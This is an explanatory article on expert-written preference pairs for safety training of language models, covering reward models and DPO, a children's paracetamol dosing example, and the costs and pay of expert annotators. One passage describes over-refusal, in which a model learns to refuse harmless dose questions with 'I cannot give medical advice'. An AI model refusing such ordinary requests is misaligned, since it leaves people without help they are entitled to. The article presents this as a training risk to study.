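# Expert-written preference pairs for AI safety training: what they cost, what they improve and when they are worth paying for

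## What preference pairs are and who can supply them

A preference pair is a training example for a language model, made up of one prompt (the text a user sends) and two answers, one marked better and one marked worse. Developers collect tens of thousands of these pairs and train models on them to produce more answers like the better ones. Most leading chatbots have had some training of this kind, so whoever supplies the pairs has a good deal of influence over how a model replies when the user is ill, in crisis or asking about something dangerous.

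In an expert-written pair, a qualified professional wrote at least the better answer. For example, a pharmacist might answer a question about medicines, or a psychiatrist might answer a message from a suicidal user. Writing these pairs is slow and expensive, and much cheaper sources exist. Whether expert-written pairs are worth paying for depends mainly on who wrote the answers, who judged them and how they are used in training.

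### A pair about paracetamol

Suppose a parent asks how much liquid paracetamol to give her four-year-old, who has a fever. Her message is the prompt. One answer asks what the child weighs and what strength is printed on the bottle, and suggests calling a pharmacist if the label is unclear. The other answer is "Give her 10 ml." A pharmacist would use the standard labels, marking the first answer as *chosen* and the second as *rejected*.

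The rejected answer could be right, depending on the strength of the liquid, which nobody has mentioned in the conversation. *Paracetamol for children*, a guidance page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), lists two strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. The dose for a child of four or five is 10 ml of the weaker liquid, which contains 240 mg. The stronger liquid is for children of six and over, and 10 ml of it contains 500 mg, a little more than double. The NHS tells parents to get medical advice after an extra dose because it can sometimes be dangerous.

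Two competent pharmacists in different countries might well write different chosen answers to the same parent's question about a dose, because guidance varies between countries. Medsafe's *How to Give Medicines to Children Safely* (2026), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, warns that the amount may depend on weight and not age, and tells parents never to guess. KidsHealth's *Safe use of paracetamol in children*, also from New Zealand, ties the dose to weight and product strength. The NHS bases the dose mainly on the product and the child's age.

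The "chosen" answer in a pair only has to be better than the other one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that both answers can be wrong and the model can still learn from the comparison. If the other answer had been "Give her 20 ml", the 10 ml guess would have been the chosen answer. This hardly matters for tone, but a dataset about doses can have every pair labelled correctly and still contain no answer that a pharmacist would approve, which is one reason to have a pharmacist write an answer.

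A third possible answer, "I cannot give medical advice", avoids the overdose but gives the parent no help. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A cautious labeller may well prefer this answer to the guess, and enough such pairs could teach a model to refuse all dose questions.

### Two ways to train on pairs

Training on human comparisons began outside language models. Lambert names 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues as the main reference. In that work, people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT made it standard practice.

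Developers usually train a model on preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT needs only good answers, so an expert's text can be used there without a rejected answer to pair it with. After SFT, developers can use pairs in two ways.

The older way goes through a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give any answer a score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

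$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge picks the chosen answer over the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

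If the reward model scores the careful paracetamol answer at 2.0 and the guess at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training lowers the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.20 here and would be 1.70 if the two scores were swapped. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability, so no particular score means "safe enough". In the next stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

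Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The derivation begins with the reinforcement learning problem just described, whose best solution has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

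$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

$L$ is the loss for one pair, and training lowers its average over the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken right after SFT. All logarithms are natural.

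Take $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the two models are identical, both fractions equal 1, and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later the careful paracetamol answer has doubled in probability and the guess has fallen to a quarter. The logarithms differ by 2.08, which times $\beta$ gives 0.21, and the loss is down to 0.59. Now suppose that the careful answer had instead fallen to half its old probability and the guess to a sixteenth. The gap between them is still eight to one, so the loss is again 0.59, although the pharmacist's answer is now less likely than before training. This is likelihood displacement: the chosen answer's own probability falls during DPO, and probability moves to answers nobody selected. (Lambert calls it preference displacement.)

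The formula also does not account for how much harm a wrong answer would do, which matters for safety. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in training grows with how wrongly the model currently orders the two answers. A pair about a double dose therefore gets no more weight than a pair about the tone of a cover letter that the model gets equally wrong. A developer can add more dose pairs, but Gao, Li and colleagues (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025) found that even correctly labelled pairs lower performance when they are too difficult for the model.

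In the standard DPO procedure, the model that is about to be trained generates both answers. Such answers are on-policy, and answers from any other source, such as a pharmacist, are off-policy. Lambert uses "on-policy" a little more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

### Four kinds of expert work

When a company reports "working with experts", the experts may have done any of several jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is more explicit than most, reporting that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of those responses or giving general guidance. OpenAI doesn't say how many people did each job, so the experts may have written many answers or only a few.

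Writing is the only one of these jobs that produces an expert-written pair. The professional starts from the prompt alone and can include things no model generated, such as the question about the bottle.

Editing a model's answer can produce a preference pair, with the edited version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of annotators write feedback on model answers and a separate group revise the answers accordingly. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had rated "not helpful", because those needed a complete rewrite. Many early editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. Wang and colleagues later used these bad edits as rejected answers and the reworked edits as chosen ones. A lightly edited answer is still mostly the model's text, so calling it expert-written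 would be misleading.

Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. The professional reads two model-written answers and picks one, which produces an expert-labelled pair. Rafailov and colleagues note that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert's explanation is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But the professional can only choose between the answers the models wrote. Professionals also disagree with each other. Researchers measure inter-rater agreement as how often, or how far beyond chance, independent raters give the same judgement. OpenAI reports agreement of 71–77% for clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable.

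The fourth job is to write rubrics, which doesn't require the expert to read any individual answer. A rubric is a list of criteria by which a person or a model scores an answer. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that has "essential" items, whose omission invalidates the response, and "pitfall" items, which carry negative weights. For the paracetamol question, an essential item might be "establishes the strength of the product", and a pitfall "gives a volume without knowing the strength". The same rubric can be used to score thousands of answers, so anything the expert forgot to include will be missing from all of those scores. A rubric can also be written without an expert. The template above is an instruction for a language model to draft 7 to 20 criteria from a question and a reference answer.

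We can learn little about one of these jobs from evidence about another. If a model improves after physicians have rated its answers, that may be a good argument for hiring physicians as raters, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to pay them to write.

### The suppliers

Professionals are one supplier among several, and for most pairs models write both answers. The real variety is in who picks the winner.

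Trained generalists are paid annotators who follow detailed instructions but are not professionals in the subject. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion dataset, more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared model-written answers, with three to five people on each sample. The boundary between generalists and experts is not sharp. Wang and colleagues required relevant qualifications for science and coding tasks but accepted an undergraduate degree in the field, which is a much weaker qualification than a licence to practise medicine. Crowd workers are people recruited online for short tasks, usually with less screening and instruction than trained generalists.

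AI feedback means preference labels or scores given by a language model instead of a person. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, from the AI company Anthropic. As Lambert describes it, people write a list of principles, then a model reads some of them along with a prompt and two answers, and picks the answer that fits those principles better.

Automatic checks can produce preference pairs without a judge. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert also describes a method for instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g". A model answers once with the instruction and once without it, and the answer written with the instruction becomes the chosen one without anyone reading either. An automatic check could confirm that 10 ml of the weaker paracetamol contains 240 mg, but it would be much harder to check automatically whether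 the model should have asked a question before answering.

| Supplier | Who writes the answers | Who decides which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts who write | A professional writes at least the chosen answer; a model or a person writes the other | The professional, in the act of writing |
| Domain experts who compare | Models | The professional |
| Trained generalists | Usually models, sometimes with human edits | Several annotators with detailed instructions |
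| Crowd workers | Usually models | Online recruits with brief instructions |
| AI judges | Models | A language model, often with written principles or a rubric |
| Automatic checks | Models | A program, or the way the pair was built |

### Why safety-critical data is a special case

A task is safety-critical if one bad answer can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. The paracetamol question and a message from someone planning suicide both meet this definition. A request for a cover letter does not, no matter how badly the model answers it.

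Public data is of limited help here. Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data, but both *HelpSteer3* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses. Those filters may have let through a question about a dose, but they probably removed much of what a crisis counsellor would want to see in the data.

Ordinary traffic contains few such cases either, so developers have to search for relevant prompts or have someone invent them. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicate possible psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. In a random sample of 10,000 messages, that would be about one of the former and five of the latter. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that at such low rates even an accurate detector can raise more false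 alarms than true ones. But it also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because the training loss measures average performance, it can improve while the model's answers to those 1,500 people get worse.

The hardest bad answers to judge are those that look fine, and many do. "Give her 10 ml" is short and confident, and it answers the question. A lay reader who has never heard of the two strengths has no reason to mark it down, and might even find the careful answer evasive. Sometimes the danger is in the prompt instead. In a separate post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes signals of risk that are subtle, spread across several messages or hidden in ordinary talk. A psychiatrist who sees only the last message and two candidate replies may miss these signals just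 as a crowd worker would.

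## How an expert-written pair is made and what it costs

At late-2026 rates of pay, an expert-written pair costs a developer about $190, though $70 or $400 would not be surprising. Hourly rates are fairly easy to find, but working times are much harder. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that the contractors sign heavy non-disclosure agreements. AI companies also have little reason to publish how long a psychiatrist spent on each answer. Any estimate of the price per pair therefore depends on guesses about working time, which are easier to judge after seeing how a pair is made.

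### Choosing prompts and writing a policy

The work starts with a search for questions the model answers badly, because an expert's time is wasted on those it already answers well. A developer can have the experts do this search. The best-documented example is Mercor, a San Francisco company that places professionals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on part-time contracts. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, its experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough for the model to get wrong, then correct the model's answers.

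The search for a question that the model can't answer can take longer than the writing. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, constructs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and that the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour. A pharmacist writing dose questions for a strong model may also find that it can answer them, and somebody has to pay for those questions too.

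Experts who are trying to beat a model also tend to write prompts that read like exam questions. The parent with the feverish four-year-old left out the child's weight and the strength of the medicine because she didn't know either mattered. A pharmacist writing the same prompt would probably include both and add a rare liver condition to make it harder. Real conversations, with identifying details removed, are a better source of prompts with ordinary omissions.

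Finding a model's failures takes more than one answer per prompt. If a model guesses a volume once in ten tries, ten answers give a 65% chance of seeing the guess at least once. A failure that occurs once in a hundred tries needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance. Generating 300 answers costs little, but having a pharmacist read them all would be expensive, so a developer would normally let a language model or a generalist do the first pass and send the pharmacist only the suspicious answers. Prompts that the model gets wrong every time aren't necessarily the best ones to use, because Gao and colleagues found that pairs can be too difficult to help.

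The developer then needs a written policy, because two competent pharmacists can write incompatible answers to the same question. For the paracetamol question, the developer has to decide which country's guidance applies, whether to always ask for the child's weight, when to send the parent to a doctor and how long the answer may be. Lambert says that the buyer and the data company agree on the instructions for bought preference data once they have a contract, and describes these instructions as intricate, with many corner cases and priorities.

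A mistake in the policy does more damage than a mistake by one writer, because every writer follows the policy. Suppose the policy requires each answer to end by recommending a doctor. That is sensible for some dose questions, but after training on a few thousand such pairs, the model may also recommend a doctor to people who only asked whether they can take a tablet with milk.

Secrecy makes the policy harder to follow. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, a digest of a longer news feature, describes a recruit called Katya who joined a project that already had hundreds of workers and did not learn whose AI it was for. A pharmacist doesn't need the company's name, but does need to know whether the reader will be a parent or a hospital nurse. If the developer wants to stay anonymous, it has to describe the intended readers in the policy.

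### Writing the two answers

On Katya's project, people wrote a prompt, then the chatbot's ideal response, then a detailed checklist of what made the response ideal. This checklist, or rubric, is useful even when the developer only wants pairs, because a second expert can use it to see what the writer was trying to do.

Good professionals don't always write good answers for the public. A dose in milligrams per kilogram may be correct but no help to a parent measuring medicine with a spoon. Long conversations also add reading time. Lambert notes that annotators normally give a preference only on the final turn, so a psychiatrist might read a dozen messages from a distressed user to write one reply.

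A more awkward problem is that some contractors ask a chatbot to do the job. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software on its contractors' computers, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman told her that the company had caught some people doing so. Those contractors were critiquing answers, and contractors who write answers from scratch have more to gain from a chatbot because writing takes longer.

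The developer then pays a professional's rate for text it could have generated for almost nothing. Worse, the text goes into the dataset as a pharmacist's independent judgement. If chatbots tend not to ask which strength the parent has, the supposed expert answer probably won't ask either, and reviewers may trust it because it has a pharmacist's name on it.

Time-tracking software is weak evidence of who wrote an answer, because a contractor can read a draft off a phone and type it in. A developer can also look at the editing history, ask writers to explain an answer on a call, or include a few prompts on which popular chatbots make a recognisable mistake. Any of these checks can lead to a false accusation. Dagens PS, citing Fast Company, describes a Trustpilot complaint from a worker whose account was closed over alleged cheating. The worker denied cheating and claimed to have lost $3,000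 in unpaid work. Doctors with other sources of income might decline the work rather than take that risk.

Experts may also want to reuse their own published writing. Laura Kittel, an academic whom Bindley interviewed, understood her Mercor contract as giving an unnamed client royalty-free rights to her existing and future papers. Mercor says the terms cover only material a worker chooses to use in a project. Even under that reading, a pharmacist who pastes in a page of her own textbook gives away rights to it, and her publisher may object.

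Either the expert or a model can write the rejected answer. An expert can do it in a few extra minutes by copying the chosen answer and introducing one important mistake, such as replacing the question about the bottle with "10 ml". The two answers then differ only in that mistake. But experts may invent mistakes that models seldom make, and training then teaches the model to avoid mistakes it was unlikely to make.

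The model's own bad answer costs nothing, because the developer already has it from the search for prompts, and it contains a mistake the model actually makes. But it will also differ from the pharmacist's answer in length, layout, tone and opening words. Lambert lists length, formatting and the first words of an answer among the unintended sources of bias in preference data. A developer can at least compare word counts before training. If nine in ten chosen answers are shorter than the rejected ones, a model could learn to write shorter answers without learning anything about doses.

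A developer could also adapt Lambert's method for instructions that a program can check, and produce the rejected answer by asking a model to respond without the requirement to establish the medicine's strength. Someone would still have to read the answer, because a good model may ask about the strength anyway, and marking that answer as rejected would discourage the behaviour the developer is paying for.

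### Review, disputes and discards

A second expert should read the pair, preferably without knowing who wrote it, and check the facts, compare the chosen answer with the policy and confirm that the rejected answer is worse. Writers are badly placed to check their own work in this way. Lambert mentions a related open question, credited to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may favour answers that agree with them.

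Review can easily become a formality. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the same record as a careful reviewer with a good batch. In other kinds of checking, the usual remedy is to plant errors, for example by putting ten answers with known mistakes into a batch of 200 and counting how many the reviewer flags. If a batch of 100 genuine answers contains ten serious mistakes and the reviewer finds seven, three dangerous answers still go into training as examples of good practice.

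How to resolve a disagreement between the writer and reviewer depends on what they disagree about. If one of them has a dose wrong, they can look it up. If the policy didn't cover the case, the developer should amend it and check the earlier pairs for the same gap. If they disagree over two reasonable ways of practising, such as more and less direct ways of asking a caller about suicide, a third expert's vote only adds another opinion. The developer can accept both answers and look for a worse one to reject, or drop the pair.

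It would be a mistake to drop every disputed pair, even though doing so is convenient. The cases professionals disagree on are often hard for models, so a dataset without them would look clean but contain mostly easy questions. It would also look cheap, because easy questions take less time to write about.

The share of data that a developer discards changes during a project. In Lambert's example, a typical contract for human preference data runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Both sides use the first weeks to adjust the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If half of the first two batches and a tenth of the other four were unusable, the buyer would discard an average of about 23% of each batch.

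Lambert writes that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He also thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model, which he treats as a normal cost of doing business.

Finished pairs also need maintenance. If a regulator changes the dose for four-year-olds, some chosen answers become wrong and some rejected ones may become right. A developer that recorded the country, guideline and policy version for each pair can find the affected ones in minutes. Without those records, the developer has to reread the whole dataset or leave in outdated pairs that contradict the new ones.

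### What the experts earn

The highest pay figures in the news are advertised maximums. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* repeats these numbers without giving a source, but notes that listings don't show how common such jobs are or how steady the hours are. Bethan Staton of the Financial Times reported offers of up to $375 for radiologists on Mercor. The highest of these figures, $1,000, comes from an Advisor Perspectives headline.

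It also matters whether a rate is per hour or per task. The job site Legal.io listed Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney* posting at "$1,750 - $2,150 / hour", but further down the posting gives that amount per task. The task is to build a realistic set of files from a public-interest lawyer's working life. Mercor's *Trial Attorney* posting offers $100–120 an hour for similar work. At those rates, $1,750–2,150 would pay for roughly 15 to 21 hours.

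Averages are more useful, but nearly all of them are Mercor's figures about itself. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found a claimed average of $86 an hour on Mercor's website. A newsroom page on the site gives more than $95, and Staton reported $95. Fast Company's *AI companies want to pick your brain for cash* gives $80. Dagens PS found $111 on Mercor's page for experts. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Fast Company in a different article that the average was about $125. EconoTimes gives $110 for October 2026.

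Mercor needs applicants, so it has a good reason to publish a high average. The average also presumably combines dermatologists' pay with that of workers like a video editor Bindley spoke to, who captions and rates clips for Mercor, a job advertised at up to $45 an hour. If so, hiring fewer caption writers would raise the average even if pay rates stayed the same.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates across platforms, using data from 7 November to 4 December 2026. Platform medians for medicine and nursing range from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, and those for law range from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO. Some of these gaps reflect hiring in different countries, but large gaps remain among roles open to US residents. For those US roles, the median for red-teaming and AI safety work, which often involves deliberately trying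 to make a model behave harmfully, is $90. The site's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gives a median of $50 for all kinds of AI training work. The site has an interest in the market, since it also offers on that page to find experts for AI companies.

Few workers have described their pay, and most of those who have report less than the adverts offer. Dagens PS reports that Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, told Fast Company his legal assignments start at around $80 an hour. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who has worked through Mercor for a year, said the rate matched his pay as a physician. An anonymous contractor told a columnist at Advisor Perspectives that they would never again earn as much as they do now.

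| Work | Dollars per hour | What the figure is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | Advertised maximum | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| Radiologists on Mercor | up to 375 | Reported maximum | Staton |
| Dermatologists on Mercor | up to 250 | Reported maximum | Wall Street Journal, via Mint |
| Doctors on Mercor | 110–250 | Advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers on Mercor | 60–150 | Advertised range | Dagens PS |
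| Medicine and nursing | 37–180 | Lowest and highest platform medians, advertised | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | 20–141 | Lowest and highest platform medians, advertised | AITraining.jobs |
| One Italian lawyer | from about 80 | Worker's account | Fast Company, via Dagens PS |
| AI trainers of all kinds | 31 | Average that Mercor compiled from job sites | Dagens PS |

An hourly rate also leaves out unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that many remote workers in Europe and the US receive no pay for training, meetings or breaks. An expert who works 60 paid hours at $125 and eight unpaid hours earns about $110 per hour worked.

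Very few of these rates are specifically for writing preference pairs. Contractors also critique answers, write rubrics and build tests. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody discusses why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. A developer who wants written answers has to compete for contractors who could do this other work instead.

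Experts are also scarce. Foody told Fast Company that demand from AI labs was three to four times what Mercor could supply, even with more than 100,000 experts in its network, though Mercor has a commercial interest in its clients believing this. Most experts also have another job. A paediatric hospitalist in Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) does about ten hours of this work a week. Pay for less specialised work, by contrast, has fallen. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* cites a Business Insider report that Mercor ended a large project for Meta in late 2025 and offered the contractors a new one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor disputed some of the details.

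### A price per pair

The cost of a usable pair depends on pay, time, waste and the platform's fee:

$$\text{cost per pair} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times (\text{writing hours} + \text{review hours})}{1 - \text{share discarded}} \times (1 + \text{fee})$$

The division accounts for discarded pairs, which the developer also pays for. If one pair in five is unusable, the developer pays for five pairs to get four usable ones.

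At Foody's rate of $125 an hour for both the writer and the reviewer, a pair that takes 40 minutes to write and 15 minutes to review costs about $115 in labour. Discarding 20% of pairs raises the cost of each usable pair to about $143, and a platform fee of 30% on top of pay raises it to about $186. Only the $125 is reported. The times, the discard rate and the fee are assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives a sense of which affect the total most.

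| Change to the example | Cost per usable pair |
|---|---|
| None | $186 |
| Pay of $80 an hour | $119 |
| Pay of $250 an hour | $372 |
| 15 minutes of writing and 5 of review | $68 |
| 90 minutes of writing and 30 of review | $406 |
| 5% discarded | $157 |
| 50% discarded | $298 |
| Fee equal to 30% of the total bill | $205 |
| 30 extra minutes to find a prompt that works | $288 |

Working time and hourly pay affect the price most. At $250 an hour, with two hours of work and half the pairs discarded, the price reaches $1,300, which might be realistic for a few very difficult cases but not for thousands of routine ones. The half hour spent finding a prompt adds $102, more than the whole fee, and is easily left out of a budget that starts with the writing. Settling disputes adds only about $10 if one pair in five needs 15 minutes from a third expert.

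A "30% fee" can mean 30% of the client's bill or 30% added to the worker's pay. Fortune (2025) reports that in an early deal to supply a software developer, before Mercor sold training data, the client paid $500 a week and Mercor kept roughly 30% of it. Keeping 30% of the bill is the same as adding 43% to the worker's pay. More recent figures allow a rough check. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. That would leave Mercor about 27% of the bill, equal to adding 37% to pay, and the example pair would cost about $196. The payout and revenue figures both come from Mercor and may not describe the same month.

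### What a label costs and what it buys

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label costs less than one cent. The RLAIF study, an earlier comparison of human and AI feedback, estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label. At Lambert's prices, the example pair costs about as much as 19 human labels at $10 each, 186 at $1 each, or more than 18,000 AI labels.

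These ratios overstate the cost of expertise, because most of the difference comes from the writing. If the same $125-an-hour pharmacist spent five minutes comparing two existing answers, with the same discards and fee, the label would cost about $17, so a developer could buy eleven labels for the price of one written pair.

A written answer can also supply the question about the bottle that both existing answers left out, whereas a label only ranks those two answers. The developer can reuse the written answer as an SFT example, as a reference when writing a rubric, or as the chosen answer in a new pair, with a rejected answer from next year's model.

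Developers also have less need to use written answers quickly. Preference data from vendors usually compares answers from current models, and Lambert warns that it can become stale if the developer isn't ready to train on it. He says buying human-written instruction data is less of a time crunch, partly because the data doesn't have to come from the model being trained. A pharmacist's answer remains correct until the guidance changes, though a newer model may no longer need it.

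However, most expert-written answers will contain a lot that the model could have written itself. In the paracetamol answer, the valuable part is one question of about ten words. If an expert could have added that question to a model's draft in five minutes, the other 35 minutes of the expert's time added very little.

### Costs that come before the first pair

A developer also has costs that hardly depend on the number of pairs. It has to find experts, check their licences, train them, write the policy and prepare its systems to receive the data. Mercor screens applicants with an AI-run video interview and pays $250 for a successful referral, according to Bindley. Such an interview may test knowledge, but someone still has to check that a physician is on the medical register.

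Lambert's example of a smaller data contract is worth about $500,000. At $186 each, that would buy about 2,700 usable pairs, which would take experts around 3,100 hours to produce. To finish in six weeks, the developer would need about 50 experts working ten hours a week each, all from the same profession if the dataset is about medicine doses. Lambert says developers have to book weeks ahead even for mathematics and coding, where demand is high.

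If each of the 50 experts gets eight paid hours of training at $125 an hour, the training costs $50,000. If three senior clinicians each spend a 40-hour week on the policy at $250 an hour, that adds $30,000. Spread over 2,700 pairs, these fixed costs add about $30 to each pair. A pilot of 500 pairs could use just ten experts but would need the same policy, so its fixed costs would be $80 a pair. A small expert dataset therefore costs more per pair than the hourly rates suggest, and the money is spent before anyone knows whether the dataset works.

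Upkeep can cost more than either. If new guidance means that experts must spend five minutes re-reading each of the 2,700 pairs and rewrite one in ten at full price, this costs about $87,000, or 17% of the pairs' original cost. A developer should probably budget for upkeep from the start if the pairs cover drug doses, because guidance changes and the old answer can be dangerous.

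## What training does with answers that an expert wrote

A pharmacist's $190 answer can be correct and clear but still change the model very little. On general tasks, the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than that of the rejected one, which is a reason to pay experts to write chosen answers. But models trained with DPO learn poorly from text they would be unlikely to write themselves, and that includes most expert answers. On safety data, carelessly chosen rejected answers can also leave a model much easier to misuse than one trained only on its own answers.

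### How much each answer matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that would minimise the DPO loss if training ran to completion. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions, that model is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

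Here $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ is how often answer $y$ appears among the chosen answers to prompt $x$, and $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is how often it appears among the rejected ones. The sign $\propto$ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the model asks about the strength of the paracetamol in 10% of its answers. For simplicity, suppose also that asking and not asking are the only two possible answers, and that $\beta$ is 1. If the rejected answers come from the model itself and 90% of the chosen answers include the question, the trained model asks it 90% of the time. If only half of the chosen answers include it, the trained model asks it 50% of the time. If 90% of the chosen answers include the question but the rejected answers are worse, with only 5% including it, the trained model asks it 95% of the time.

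In the experiments too, the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than that of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after SFT but before DPO. They collected several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to sort them into five tiers. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. Tülu scored 12.7 before DPO. They then trained it on 41,633 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. When the rejected answers were always the worst ones, raising the chosen answers from "low" to "best" lifted the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answers were always the best ones, changing the rejected answers from "worst" to "high" lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6.

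Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers raised the score more than a wider gap in quality between the two answers, which is what many developers look for. Better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen answers the same and widening the gap with worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The case against paying an expert to write the rejected answer is fairly strong. The five extra minutes this takes per pair would cost about $46,000 over a $500,000 contract, enough to buy about 245 more pairs. The model's own bad answers are free and may be better. When Pan and colleagues took a tenth of the data from the model's own rejected answers, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. However, with good chosen answers, the score on a truthfulness benchmark fell by about two points.

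The same work suggests that a developer may not need pairs at all. Pan and colleagues consider a set-up in which an expert writes the chosen answers once and the model generates new rejected answers throughout training. They prove that, when $\beta$ is small, each step of DPO is then nearly the same as a step of SFT on the chosen answers plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their test of this set-up, DPO scored 37.6 and plain SFT 35.8. A developer who already has a few thousand good answers from pharmacists could therefore try SFT first, then check how much DPO adds.

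However, these experiments used a reward model to pick the "best" answers, and none of the benchmarks tested safety. A reward model might well put an answer that confidently states a wrong dose in the top tier.

### Learning from two weak answers

There is also good evidence that the chosen answer needn't be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes.

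In their simplest experiment, the researchers counted bold section headings. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4, as expected from imitation. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1.

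The effect also appears with ordinary answer quality, though it is much smaller. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with even weaker ones, raised it to 64.5. In a larger test, they had a 3-billion-parameter model write all the chosen answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter model write all the rejected ones, and used no judge. The resulting model matched the published Tülu 3 model on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's data came from much larger models and its GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000.

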